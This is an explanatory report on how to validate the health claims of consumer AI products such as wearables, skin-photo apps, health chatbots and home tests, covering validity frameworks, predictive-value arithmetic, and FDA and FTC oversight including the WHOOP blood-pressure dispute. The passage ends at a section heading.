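# Validating AI Health Claims Sold Directly to Consumers

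## What do consumer AI health products claim, and what would prove a claim?

Consumer AI health products are apps, devices and testing services that use software trained on data to tell people something about their own health. Companies offer them directly to consumers, so no clinician has to order the product or read the result. Examples include a watch that checks for signs of high blood pressure and a chatbot that explains blood test results. Some of these products passed a regulator's review before sale, but many did not.

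KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found in May 2026 that 29% of American adults turn to AI tools or chatbots for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% ever use a chatbot for a health reason, based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. A quarter of all adults use one to work out what is causing their symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The last use is probably the riskiest, because a wrong answer could mean that no professional ever looks at the problem.

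In the Pew survey, 95% of people who consult chatbots about health called the information at least somewhat helpful. This is weak evidence that the information was right, because people who could reliably spot a wrong answer would have less need to ask. KFF found that 56% of adults, and 69% of monthly users, are confident they can tell true from false health information when it comes from a chatbot, but neither survey tested whether they could.

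### Four kinds of product

Wearables infer a condition from sensor data. Apple (2025) describes how the Apple Watch does this for hypertension. The watch shines light into the skin and records changes in blood volume (photoplethysmography). About every two hours, if the wearer is sitting still, it takes a 60-second segment of this signal. One model, trained on recordings without blood pressure data, reduces the segment to a set of features. Other models, trained against readings from home blood pressure cuffs, turn those features into a risk score. The software averages the waking scores over 30 days and notifies the user if the average passes a threshold. The watch does not measure blood pressure, so the user does not get a reading.

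The FDA, which reviews medical devices in the United States, cleared the feature on 11 September 2025, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA clears Apple Watch algorithm for detecting hypertension*. Apple (2025) said in December that it expected to notify more than a million people with undiagnosed hypertension in the first year. Oura has sold about 5.5 million smart rings, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and now markets blood tests to the people who wear them.

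Skin photo apps ask users to photograph a mole or a rash with their phone. Acina's *AI Dermatologist*, on the US App Store, returns a "preliminary visual assessment" and stores the pictures so that the user can follow a spot over time. One result costs $3.99 and a year's subscription $99.99. In the listing, Acina calls the app a "pre-assessment tool" and states that it "is not a diagnostic tool". An Australian listing from June 2025, preserved on the app-tracking site AppFollow, made a stronger claim, offering to "identify any potential skin conditions that require attention". That listing was in the Medical category, while the US one is under Health & Fitness. The wording matters legally because a maker's claims help determine whether a product counts as a medical device. It also affects whether a claim can be tested. An app that offers to identify skin conditions can be shown to be wrong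 about them, but it is hard to say what finding would refute an offer to highlight areas that "may deserve your attention". SkinVision, a competitor that holds a European device certificate, reports more than 5 million skin checks for over 3 million people.

Chatbots answer questions about symptoms, and increasingly about the user's own records. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that American users could connect hospital records and data from Apple's Health app, so that ChatGPT could compare a new lab result with old ones or summarise what had changed since the last appointment. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask it health questions, up from 230 million in January. That month, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described an earlier version as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company nevertheless makes claims about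 the advice its models give. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* quotes Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president for health products, as saying that the latest models recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid needless escalation 99% of the time.

Mail-in testing services use AI to interpret samples that customers collect at home. Viome sells a kit for stool, blood and saliva, measures gene expression in the samples, and uses the data to recommend foods and make custom supplements. In its launch announcement, Viome said the test would help customers "slow aging, and make illness optional". Viome also sells a home test for oral and throat cancer. The National Advertising Division, an advertising industry self-regulator, reviewed that test's advertising in March 2026. BBB National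 Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain CancerDetect® Claims Supported* (2026) reports that Viome had a reasonable basis for certain claims to detect biomarkers associated with early-stage cancer, but that the reviewers recommended it change or drop others, including messages about diagnosing cancer.

These products increasingly use one another's data. Function Health sells blood testing to hundreds of thousands of members, and ChatGPT can read a member's Function results. A person can therefore order a test, receive the results and get advice about them without a clinician at any step. An error in the test then carries through to the advice.

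### Four claims, three kinds of validity

The Viome review depended on the difference between finding a biomarker and diagnosing a disease, and most disputes about these products involve a similar distinction. A product can claim that it measures something correctly, detects a condition, advises the right action, or improves health, and proving one of these claims does not prove the next. For the watch, the claims would be that the sensor captures the pulse signal accurately, that notifications go to people who have hypertension, that the advice to take cuff readings and see a doctor is sound, and that wearers have fewer strokes.

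The usual terms for distinguishing such claims come from genetics. In the 1990s, laboratories began selling predictive genetic tests before anyone had properly assessed them. *Promoting Safe and Effective Genetic Testing in the United States*, a 1997 task force report hosted by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), describes a few cases in which some people were wrongly told they were at risk and underwent unnecessary or harmful treatment, while others who needed treatment were told they were normal. The task force wanted evidence of analytical validity, clinical validity and usefulness before tests entered routine use.

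A follow-up project turned those criteria into a working method called ACCE. The Foundation for Blood Research developed it under an agreement with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Palomaki, McClain and Haddow's *ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests* (2005). CLN, a laboratory medicine magazine, dates the project to 2000–2004. ACCE stands for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. The ACCE Core Group's *Introduction to ACCE* lists 44 questions under these headings, and most of them apply to AI products with little change.

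**Analytical validity** is how correctly and repeatably a test measures what it is meant to measure. A genetic test, for example, measures a stretch of DNA. An ACCE review checks whether anyone has repeated the measurement on the same specimen and how often the test gives no usable result. A similar check for a skin app is to photograph one mole twice, in different light, and see whether the answer changes. For a chatbot, the check is to describe the same symptoms in different words. Unusable results are common enough to matter. Apple's validation study enrolled 2,229 people but excluded 366 from its main analysis because the watch or the comparison cuff yielded too little data or because there were major departures from the protocol.

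**Clinical validity** is how well a result identifies or predicts the health condition in question. A product with a flawless sensor still lacks clinical validity if the signal it measures has little to do with the disease.

**Clinical utility** is whether using the result leaves people better off, after accounting for harms and costs. The ACCE questions under this heading cover how a positive or negative result affects a patient's care, whether an effective remedy exists, whether people can get it, and what risks the follow-up tests carry.

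The claim to measure correctly needs analytical validity, the claim to detect needs clinical validity as well, and the claim to improve health needs clinical utility. The claim to advise the right action is harder to classify because the framework was designed for laboratory tests. A clinician usually turns a test result into advice, but a chatbot gives the advice directly. Comparing that advice with what physicians would recommend for a set of test cases is close to a study of clinical validity. Testing whether people follow the advice and benefit from it is a study of clinical utility. OpenAI's 99% figures come from the company's own evaluations of what the model recommends, so they are relevant to clinical validity but don't show whether people follow the advice or benefit from it.

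Direct proof of utility is rare even in medicine. *The Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention (EGAPP™) initiative* (Teutsch, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes how an expert panel that built on ACCE handled this lack. The panel first looked for studies that linked the use of a test to health outcomes. Where it found none, it assembled a chain of evidence that the test measures accurately, that the measurement tracks the disorder, and that knowing the result improves care. Such a chain can support a conclusion without a trial of the whole, but only if no link is missing. For consumer products, the last link includes how a person acting alone responds to the result.

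ACCE organises evidence but does not set a pass mark. *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (National Academies, 2017) lists it among four common methods for evaluating genetic tests, and notes that only two of the four, including EGAPP, aim specifically at reaching decisions. An ACCE review also cannot begin until someone has specified the disorder and the setting. The 1997 task force described a blood test in pregnancy that the FDA had approved for detecting neural tube defects. When researchers noticed that low values also pointed to Down syndrome, doctors quickly adopted the test for that purpose without formal validation, although it performed worse there. The task force concluded that every intended use needs its own validation. A general chatbot has no single disorder or setting, so calling it "clinically validated" means very little unless the claim specifies the use.

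### What a positive result is worth

Clinical validity comes down to a few numbers. **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags. **Specificity** is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Advertisements like to quote these two, but a user who has just received an alert wants to know something else, namely how likely the alert is to be true. That is the **positive predictive value**, the share of positive results that are correct in a given population. It depends on prevalence, the share of the population who have the condition:

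positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 10,000 people use an app whose sensitivity and specificity are both 94%. If 2% of them have the disease, the app flags 188 of those 200 people. It also flags 6% of the 9,800 healthy users, or 588 people, so 188 of its 776 alerts (24%) are right. If 30% of the users had the disease instead, 2,820 of 3,240 alerts (87%) would be right.

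| Per 10,000 users | 2% have the disease | 30% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 3,000 |
| True positives | 188 | 2,820 |
| Missed cases | 12 | 180 |
| False positives | 588 | 420 |
| Share of positives that are correct | 24% | 87% |
| Share of all answers that are correct | 94% | 94% |

The app is the same in both columns. A company that tested it in the second group could truthfully report that 87% of its alerts were correct, then sell it to the first group, where three alerts in four are false.

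The bottom row shows why accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor thing to advertise. A rival app that ignored its input and always answered "no disease" would be right about 9,800 of the 10,000 people in the 2% group. Its accuracy would be 98%, four points higher than the real app's, but it would miss all 200 people who were ill. An accuracy figure is meaningful only alongside the prevalence, and preferably with sensitivity and specificity given separately.

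The same arithmetic applies to advice. If OpenAI's two 99% figures are correct and, purely for illustration, one health conversation in a thousand involves a real emergency, then out of a million conversations the model would send 990 of the 1,000 true emergencies to hospital, along with 9,990 people who did not need to go. About 9% of its emergency warnings would be correct. That might be a good trade, given the harm a missed emergency can do, but it depends on how much harm the false alarms do. The two percentages don't measure either harm, so they can't establish the model's utility.

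### Why buyers differ from the patients in the study

The 1997 task force insisted that validation studies draw on people who represent the test's intended users. This is difficult for consumer products because people decide for themselves whether to use them.

Prevalence is the most obvious difference. *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.69 million requests to a free skin-photo web app from 228 countries. According to the paper, most datasets for testing such software contain fewer than ten benign cases for every malignant one. In real use, the algorithm's first guess was a malignancy in roughly 2% of requests, from 0.9% in Africa to 2.6% in North America. The true share of cancers is unknown because these guesses were not confirmed diagnoses, but the population looks much closer to the first column of the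 table than to the second.

Self-selection can also raise the rate of disease among users. Dutch health insurers made SkinVision available to 2.2 million people, and about 1% took it up, according to a researcher quoted by The Hospitalist. Someone who downloads a skin app because a mole has started to change is more likely than average to have skin cancer. But younger people, who have lower rates of many diseases, are more likely to use chatbots for health. Pew found that 44% of adults under 30 do, against 17% of those aged 65 and over. The net effect will vary by product, and working it out requires data on the actual users.

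Sensitivity and specificity may shift too, although textbook arithmetic holds them fixed. Teutsch and colleagues warn that a test's performance can vary with the setting and with who takes it. When a study tested SkinVision's app on high-risk patients at an academic dermatology clinic, the company responded that such clinics see more atypical cases, which can affect specificity, and that the researchers had photographed areas its instructions exclude, such as very hairy skin. These points are fair, but they apply equally to any favorable result from a clinic, and ordinary users may not follow the instructions either.

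People at home also test differently. A doctor usually knows the patient's age and history and examines a spot that somebody had a reason to worry about, while an app user can scan every spot. With a specificity of 94%, a person who checks ten harmless moles has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Follow-up is also less certain than for a patient already in a clinic, and a correct alert may not lead to care for users who have trouble seeing a provider. In a KFF poll from March 2026, 19% of people who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider or of an available appointment.

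### Who might check a claim

In the United States, several bodies share responsibility for overseeing these products. The FDA can demand evidence before sale (premarket review), but only for products that count as medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising and can require a company to produce the evidence for its claims, usually once the advertisement is already running. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services administers quality standards for the laboratories that process mail-in samples, under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The states license health professionals, and some have begun to apply those powers to software. For example, a California law signed in October 2025 bars AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care and lets licensing boards penalise violations (Chen, Li and colleagues,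 2026, *Directional AI Advice*).

Each body reviews a different part of the evidence. The 1997 task force observed that CLIA required laboratories to demonstrate analytical validity but had no provision for reviewing the rest of the evidence. The FDA considered clinical validity but generally did not consider data on what happened to people after they received their results. No government policy required developers to collect evidence of clinical validity and utility for every predictive genetic test.

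AI products have added new gaps in oversight. Chen and colleagues point out that general-purpose models face no premarket review, even though they now answer health questions on an enormous scale. Whether a wearable needs FDA clearance can depend on what its maker claims. *Striking a Balance*, by Perakslis, Nolen and colleagues, gives the example of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A device marketed as detecting sleep apnoea may need clearance, while one sold as a "sleep improvement system" can fall entirely outside FDA oversight.

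## How does a product that gives health advice avoid FDA review?

A company can sell health advice in the United States without FDA review if its product doesn't meet the legal definition of a medical device or fits one of the exclusions Congress wrote in 2016. The FDA also chooses not to regulate some products that it considers devices. And a company can dispute the FDA's view and keep selling, as the wearables maker WHOOP did in 2025. In most of these cases, nobody outside the company has to see evidence that the product works before people start using it.

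### The definition of a device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device by its purpose. An instrument, machine, implant or related article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose disease or other conditions, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. In its policy on software functions, the FDA gives the example of an app that switches on a light. The app is not a device if the company sells it for lighting up objects in general. If the company promotes it to doctors as a light for examining patients, its intended use resembles that of an ophthalmoscope, which is a device.

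Under the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (the eCFR is the online code of federal regulations), a product's intended use depends on the maker's "objective intent", not just on what the maker declares. Regulators can infer this intent from the company's statements, the product's design or the circumstances in which the company distributes it. They can also consider whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. But if a device already has FDA authorisation, the agency will not infer a new intended use solely because the company knows that health care providers use it that way. This exception doesn't obviously help the maker of an unreviewed app that consumers use on their own.

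The FDA does not review every medical device before sale. Makers of Class I devices, generally the lowest-risk kind, must register with the FDA, follow quality rules and report certain injuries and malfunctions, but most of these devices need no review before sale. For most Class II devices, the maker must also file a premarket notification, or 510(k), showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

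### What Congress took out

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* covers four of them: software for running a health care facility, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping patient records, and for transferring or displaying data. The healthy lifestyle exclusion matters most for consumer products, but it applies only if the software is "unrelated to" diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease.

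The fifth exclusion is for decision support, meaning software that helps someone decide about care. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software must meet all four of these criteria to qualify:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
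3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Most consumer AI products fail at least one of these criteria. A skin app fails the first because the FDA treats any photograph as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if the user took it for another reason. A wearable that looks for disease in a stream of sensor readings also fails the first. The FDA counts a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but it counts repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

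A chatbot that works from typed symptoms might meet the first two criteria, but it fails the third because its user is a patient. The FDA states that software functions offering recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". The exclusion depends on a trained reader who can catch mistakes. The FDA warns that even clinicians may miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's suggestion, and patients are usually in a worse position to notice an error.

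### Why advice to patients still goes unreviewed

On this reading of the statute, much patient-facing software should be subject to FDA regulation. Much of it avoids regulation through enforcement discretion, the agency's decision not to apply rules that it believes it could apply. An FDA list of such software includes programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional, and questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. The FDA reasons that this software poses a lower risk to the public. The FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* sets the general rule, which extends discretion to software that helps people manage their own condition "without providing specific treatment suggestions".

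According to the law firm Cooley (2023), an earlier draft of the FDA's decision-support guidance would have placed some advice to patients under enforcement discretion. The final version, issued in September 2022, instead referred developers to other FDA policies. The 2026 version does the same, so developers have to consult several documents to work out whether their product needs review.

| What the software does for a patient | FDA's position |
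|---|---|
| Gives general education about a condition | Not a device |
| Encourages sleep or exercise, with no link to disease | Not a device |
| Suggests possible conditions from a symptom checklist | May be a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Recommends a type of health care facility | May be a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Sends a photograph of a skin lesion to a clinician | May be a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
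| Gives a patient-specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation | A device, and a focus of FDA oversight |

Suggesting possible conditions is hard to distinguish from giving a patient-specific diagnosis. A program that lists five explanations for a 54-year-old's chest pain, with heart attack at the top, could arguably be doing either. The rationale that such software poses little risk is also doubtful for this user, because choosing between an emergency department now and a clinic next week may be the most important decision in the episode. The FDA's list sets no standard for how often the software must get that choice right.

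### The guidances of 6 January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidances on decision support and general wellness. The FDA presented the revisions as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (2026) by Danzis and Dworkin, lawyers at Covington & Burling. Guidance explains how the agency currently interprets the law and is not binding.

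The decision-support revision mostly concerns clinicians. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exclusion. Critics, including Senator Bill Cassidy, argued that the FDA was adding limits that Congress had not written. The agency now exercises enforcement discretion for software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Some of the other edits changed little. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the new wording on what counts as a pattern "more a clarification than a real change". The FDA reissued this guidance on 29 January and kept the statement that advice to patients falls within the device definition.

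The general wellness revision matters more to consumers. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) replaced a 2019 version and kept its two-part test: a product must have only a wellness use and must present a low risk. A wellness use can mean promoting general health, such as fitness or sleep, without mentioning disease. It can also mean encouraging healthy choices that "may help" people reduce their risk of a chronic disease or live well with one, if the link between those choices and the disease is generally accepted.

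The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that these products differ in legal status. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease is not legally a device. The FDA exercises enforcement discretion over software that mentions reducing the risk of a disease, and over hardware with either kind of claim. The FDA reviews none of these products, so the difference in status does not change the result for the buyer.

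The FDA may now accept a product as a wellness product if it uses non-invasive sensing to estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability. The maker must not intend the readings for diagnosis or treatment, offer the product as a substitute for an authorised device, or prompt specific clinical action. If the values mimic those that clinicians use, the maker must have validated them. The FDA's examples include a wearable for elite athletes that monitors electrolytes, lactate and haemoglobin. A glucose sensor with microneedles does not qualify, however the maker words its claims, because the needles pierce the skin.

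The validation condition is loose. The FDA gives "manufacturer testing" and "peer-reviewed clinical literature" as examples, but it does not specify a maximum error, sample size or study population, or ask the company to submit the results. The condition covers analytical validity but not clinical validity. The FDA cautions that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

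A company that validates its product properly may also find it hard to say so. The FDA bars wellness products from claiming to be clinically accurate, medical grade or equivalent to an authorised device. Danzis and Dworkin ask how a developer can say its readings are reliable without making one of these claims. A shopper comparing two bands may therefore not know which company did the better study.

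When a reading falls outside the range "appropriate for general wellness use", a wellness product may notify the user that evaluation by a health professional may be helpful. The notification may not name a disease or medical condition, or call the reading abnormal, pathological or diagnostic. It also may not include a clinical threshold, a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation, and the product may not provide ongoing alerts for managing a disease. These limits prevent a company from diagnosing users through notifications, but also from conveying urgency. For example, a wellness band that shows a blood pressure of 190/125, which needs prompt attention if accurate, can suggest that a professional's evaluation may be helpful but cannot tell the wearer that the reading is dangerously high.

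### The WHOOP dispute

The blood pressure provision followed a public fight with WHOOP, which sells a screenless fitness band. In May 2025, the company was marketing a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. According to SGB Media, a sporting goods publication, the user calibrates the band once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff, and the software then estimates systolic and diastolic pressure each morning from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow patterns during sleep. WHOOP said it had trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validated the results against clinical readings.

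FDA officials met the company twice that month. WHOOP argued that the feature fell under the healthy lifestyle exclusion and said it would keep selling it. On 14 July the FDA sent a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). The agency argued mainly that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product designed to estimate it has a diagnostic purpose whatever its maker says. The FDA added that it had long treated blood pressure monitors as devices even when their labels did not mention hypertension. It also objected to WHOOP's gauge, which used green, yellow and orange to indicate a target range.

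The FDA replied that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the design of the product, and cited evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It also rejected the idea that the feature was low risk. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone who has hypertension, and might even lead them to dismiss a correct high reading at the doctor's office as nerves ("white coat hypertension"). The dispute was about who should check WHOOP's estimates, and the FDA did not present evidence in its letter that they were wrong.

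WHOOP refused to disable the feature, as *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that August. Some specialists thought the FDA had overreached. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) called the agency's approach aggressive and noted that less than a month before the warning, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Congress he wanted all Americans to use wearables, naming WHOOP among them. *WHOOP, There It Is* (Karow, 2026) argued that the "inherently associated" theory would turn bathroom scales into medical devices, since weight is just as closely associated with diagnosing obesity.

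Karow, a medical device consultant, also criticized WHOOP for advertising "medical-grade" insights and for selling the blood pressure feature in its most expensive subscription tier, alongside features that the FDA had cleared. She thought that needing a cuff for calibration weakened the claim that the band was doing nothing medical. These are good points against WHOOP's marketing, but most of them would no longer apply if the company changed its wording and packaging. The FDA's main argument would still apply, because it rested on what the feature measured.

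The agency then gave up that argument. Its January 2026 guidance includes the example of a wrist-worn product for assessing "activity and recovery" that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure from an optical sensor, which closely describes WHOOP's band. The FDA now accepts such a product if its blood pressure values are validated and its maker does not imply a medical use. The agency closed the case on 17 June 2026. Its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), cited the new guidance and changes to the product and its labelling, and said that the FDA did not intend to enforce device requirements against the feature "as modified". The agency did not concede that the feature had never been a device, and the letter mentions no accuracy data. A WHOOP spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the changes were "purely visual".

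The FDA's two positions on risk are hard to reconcile. In 2025 it held that estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function", but in 2026 it found that the technology in its example posed no risk that would require regulatory controls. This seems to be because the wellness test mainly covers physical hazards, such as needles, lasers and radiation. In another example, a workout tracker, the FDA acknowledges that inaccuracy is a risk, but does not count it against the product as long as the maker makes no disease claims. This approach assumes that people will take a blood pressure reading less seriously if the box says "wellness", although the agency's own evidence from 2025 suggests that at least some of them don't.

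### One sensor, two claims

Suppose a company makes a wristband that estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor, and sells it as two products with identical hardware and calculations. It advertises the Recovery Band as a way to see how sleep and training affect the body, and this band shows an estimate each morning. It advertises the Hypertension Band as a way to detect high blood pressure, and this band notifies wearers if their average passes a threshold.

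| | Recovery Band | Hypertension Band |
|---|---|---|
| FDA status | General wellness product | Medical device |
| Accuracy of the readings | The maker must have validated them, and its own testing can be enough | The maker must give the FDA evidence of performance |
| Detection of hypertension | Nothing to prove, and the maker may not claim it | Evidence of the band's sensitivity and specificity |
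| Review before sale | None | Usually a 510(k), comparing the band with a device already on the market |
| Notifications | May say that a professional's evaluation may be helpful | May name hypertension and advise specific action, within the limits of the clearance |
| Duties after sale | No FDA device duties enforced | Quality system, injury reports, and reports of certain corrections and recalls |
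| Proof that wearers end up healthier | Not required | Not usually required |

Advertising law applies to both bands. The Apple Watch feature described earlier took the second route. Apple had to support a claim about detecting hypertension, even though its watch never shows a blood pressure reading. A wellness band can show one without having to support any claim about hypertension.

The difference affects what counts as an error. Suppose the band's estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. American guidelines define hypertension as starting at a systolic pressure of 130. A wearer whose true pressure is 135 would see a number below 130 about 27% of the time, and one whose true pressure is 125 would see 130 or more equally often. The maker of the Recovery Band could still report that its values agree with a cuff on average.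 For the Hypertension Band, the same errors could become missed cases and false alarms, which lower the sensitivity and specificity that the FDA examines. Averaging over many days would help if the errors vary from day to day, but not if the algorithm consistently reads too low for a particular person.

### Where chatbots fit

General-purpose chatbots avoid FDA review mainly on the basis of their intended use. The FDA does not regard general-purpose products as devices, because their makers do not intend them for diagnosis or treatment. Nor does it regard software for general patient education as a device, even if the software filters information to suit the individual. A chatbot that people use to write emails, plan holidays and ask about a rash fits the description of a general-purpose product reasonably well.

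Versions built for health are harder to classify. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not meant for diagnosis or treatment, and the terms of service for such products often say that the output is for information only. Under the regulation, these statements are only part of the evidence of intent. OpenAI also invites users to connect their hospital records and knows how many people ask ChatGPT about their health, and one of its executives publicly vouches for its models' emergency advice.

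These facts could support a strong argument that a product's function should outweigh its wording. The regulation lets the FDA consider a product's design and known use, and in the WHOOP letter the agency held that disclaimers could not exempt a product from review when its design contradicted them. A chatbot that reads a person's test results and tells them which disease they probably have is giving a patient-specific diagnosis to a lay user, which the FDA lists as a focus of its oversight.

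The other side can reply that a company's knowledge of a use is only one sign that it intends that use. People also diagnose themselves with search engines and medical textbooks, and nobody proposes to clear those as devices. Karow argues similarly that a few users' misuse of fitness trackers shouldn't decide how the law classifies them. A 510(k) would also be hard to apply, because it reviews a product for a defined use and a chatbot will answer almost anything. This reply is stronger for the general assistant than for a health version, because a company that builds a feature for interpreting medical records has chosen a use, even if it is a broad one.

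The January guidances did not resolve the argument. Danzis and Dworkin write that neither one directly addresses consumer medical chatbots, and the Congressional Research Service found that the wellness guidance does not specifically address AI products. Boubker, writing for the law firm Foley & Lardner, reads the guidances as covering AI chatbots. As written, neither policy fits a health chatbot well. The decision-support exclusion applies only to software for health professionals, and the FDA denies wellness status to products whose interface or functionality refers to specific diseases, which includes a chatbot that discusses a user's diabetes.

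In a television interview on 6 January, quoted by Karow, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said that companies whose device or software is "simply providing information" can operate without FDA regulation. The written policy doesn't go that far, because a diagnosis is also information and the policy doesn't exempt software that provides one. But a company deciding whether to seek clearance may give Makary's remarks as much weight as the guidance, since he leads the agency that would have to act against the company. The FDA returned to the subject in a discussion paper in August 2026.

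### The case for light regulation

Many wellness products do not need regulatory review. *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026) quotes the physician Jorge Nieva as saying that the federal government doesn't need to regulate fitness trackers or apps that help people relax or sleep. If a relaxation app does nothing, the user loses a little time and money. Reviewing thousands of such apps would take FDA staff away from products that can injure people, and would favour large companies that can afford the process. Another physician, Thomas Kingsley, told Pratt that the FDA's new guidance mostly formalises how the agency already handled these products.

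WHOOP's defenders extend the argument to blood pressure. Karow asks what harm there is in letting someone with hypertension get an idea of their pressure, when the next step after a warning sign is probably a proper test. That may well be true of people who see a high number, but the FDA's concern in 2025 was that people who see a falsely normal number have no reason to get tested. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so nothing else may alert them. Neither the FDA's warning letter nor its new guidance cited a study of whether wellness readings prompt more useful check-ups than they prevent.

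Enforcement discretion is also easy to reverse. Danzis and Dworkin warn developers that it is policy rather than law and may not survive a change of administration. The FDA went from treating WHOOP's feature as a violation to tolerating it in under a year, without any change in the statute.

Karow sees a new boundary forming between collecting data, which counts as wellness, and interpreting it, which counts as medicine. That boundary is harder to defend when people use products together. A wellness band can show a reading of 138/86 without comment, and the wearer can then ask a chatbot, which may answer that the reading is in the range for stage 1 hypertension. Together, the two products have done roughly what the Hypertension Band does, but the wellness band's maker has made no disease claim, the chatbot's maker has disclaimed diagnosis, and the FDA has reviewed neither product.

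## What happens when a company cannot back an advertised health claim?

A company that avoids FDA review still needs evidence for what it tells customers. The FTC can make the company withdraw a health claim it cannot support, and can sometimes take back the money the company earned. Most of the FTC's cases against health apps have ended in settlements, and some sellers paid nothing.

### The evidence an advertiser must hold

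The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which replaced a 1998 guide in 2022, reduces advertising law to two principles. An advertisement must be truthful and not misleading, and the advertiser must have adequate support, or substantiation, for every objective claim before the advertisement runs. Health claims need "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which means tests or studies that experts in the relevant condition have conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The research must also be strong enough, alongside everything else known on the subject, to show that the claim is true.

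Because a company must have evidence for a health claim before advertising it, the FTC does not have to prove that an app gives wrong answers. It can bring a case on the ground that the company had no adequate reason to believe the answers were right, which is a violation even if they were.

The FTC also ignores most of the distinctions that decide whether the FDA reviews a product. The FDA looks at what the maker intends, while the FTC looks at what reasonable consumers understand, including claims that an advertisement only implies. Wellness wording therefore gives less protection. FTC staff consider "may" and "helps" too vague to qualify a claim, although phrases like "may help" keep a product within the FDA's wellness policy. Disclaimers also give less protection. In one staff example, an acne app's store page promises better skin and then states that the app is for entertainment only.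 Staff say the disclaimer contradicts the promise but doesn't cancel it.

Press interviews count as advertising. An OpenAI executive gave a reporter 99% figures on emergency advice, so the company probably needed evidence to support them, though it had no duty to publish that evidence.

In a 1972 case involving the drug company Pfizer, the FTC set out six factors for deciding how much evidence an advertiser needs. Here they are applied to an app that checks photographs of moles for cancer:

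| Pfizer factor | For a mole-checking app |
|---|---|
| Type of product | Health products need relatively strong evidence |
| Type of claim | Users cannot check the answer without a medical examination, which calls for a stricter standard |
| Benefits of a truthful claim | An accurate app could lead to earlier treatment |
| Cost of developing the evidence | Researchers need photographs of moles that a laboratory has also examined, which is expensive but feasible |
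| Consequences of a false claim | Someone with melanoma could put off seeing a doctor |
| What experts would require | Dermatologists would probably want a comparison with biopsy results |

The FTC often weighs benefits and cost together so that expensive research doesn't keep useful information from the public, but it does not accept high cost as an excuse for having no evidence.

Lawyers for advertisers argue that the FTC has moved away from these factors. Its 2022 guidance treats randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to use a product or not, as the general requirement for health benefit claims. The law firm Keller and Heckman objects in *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules* that this skips the Pfizer analysis. Kelley Drye argues in *Misguided* that the agency is applying a drug-level standard to products that aren't drugs. The guidance isn't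 legally binding, so a court could side with the critics. But their objection matters less for a product that only claims to detect a disease, because showing clinical validity requires comparing its results with a reliable diagnosis, not running a randomised trial.

### Calmara

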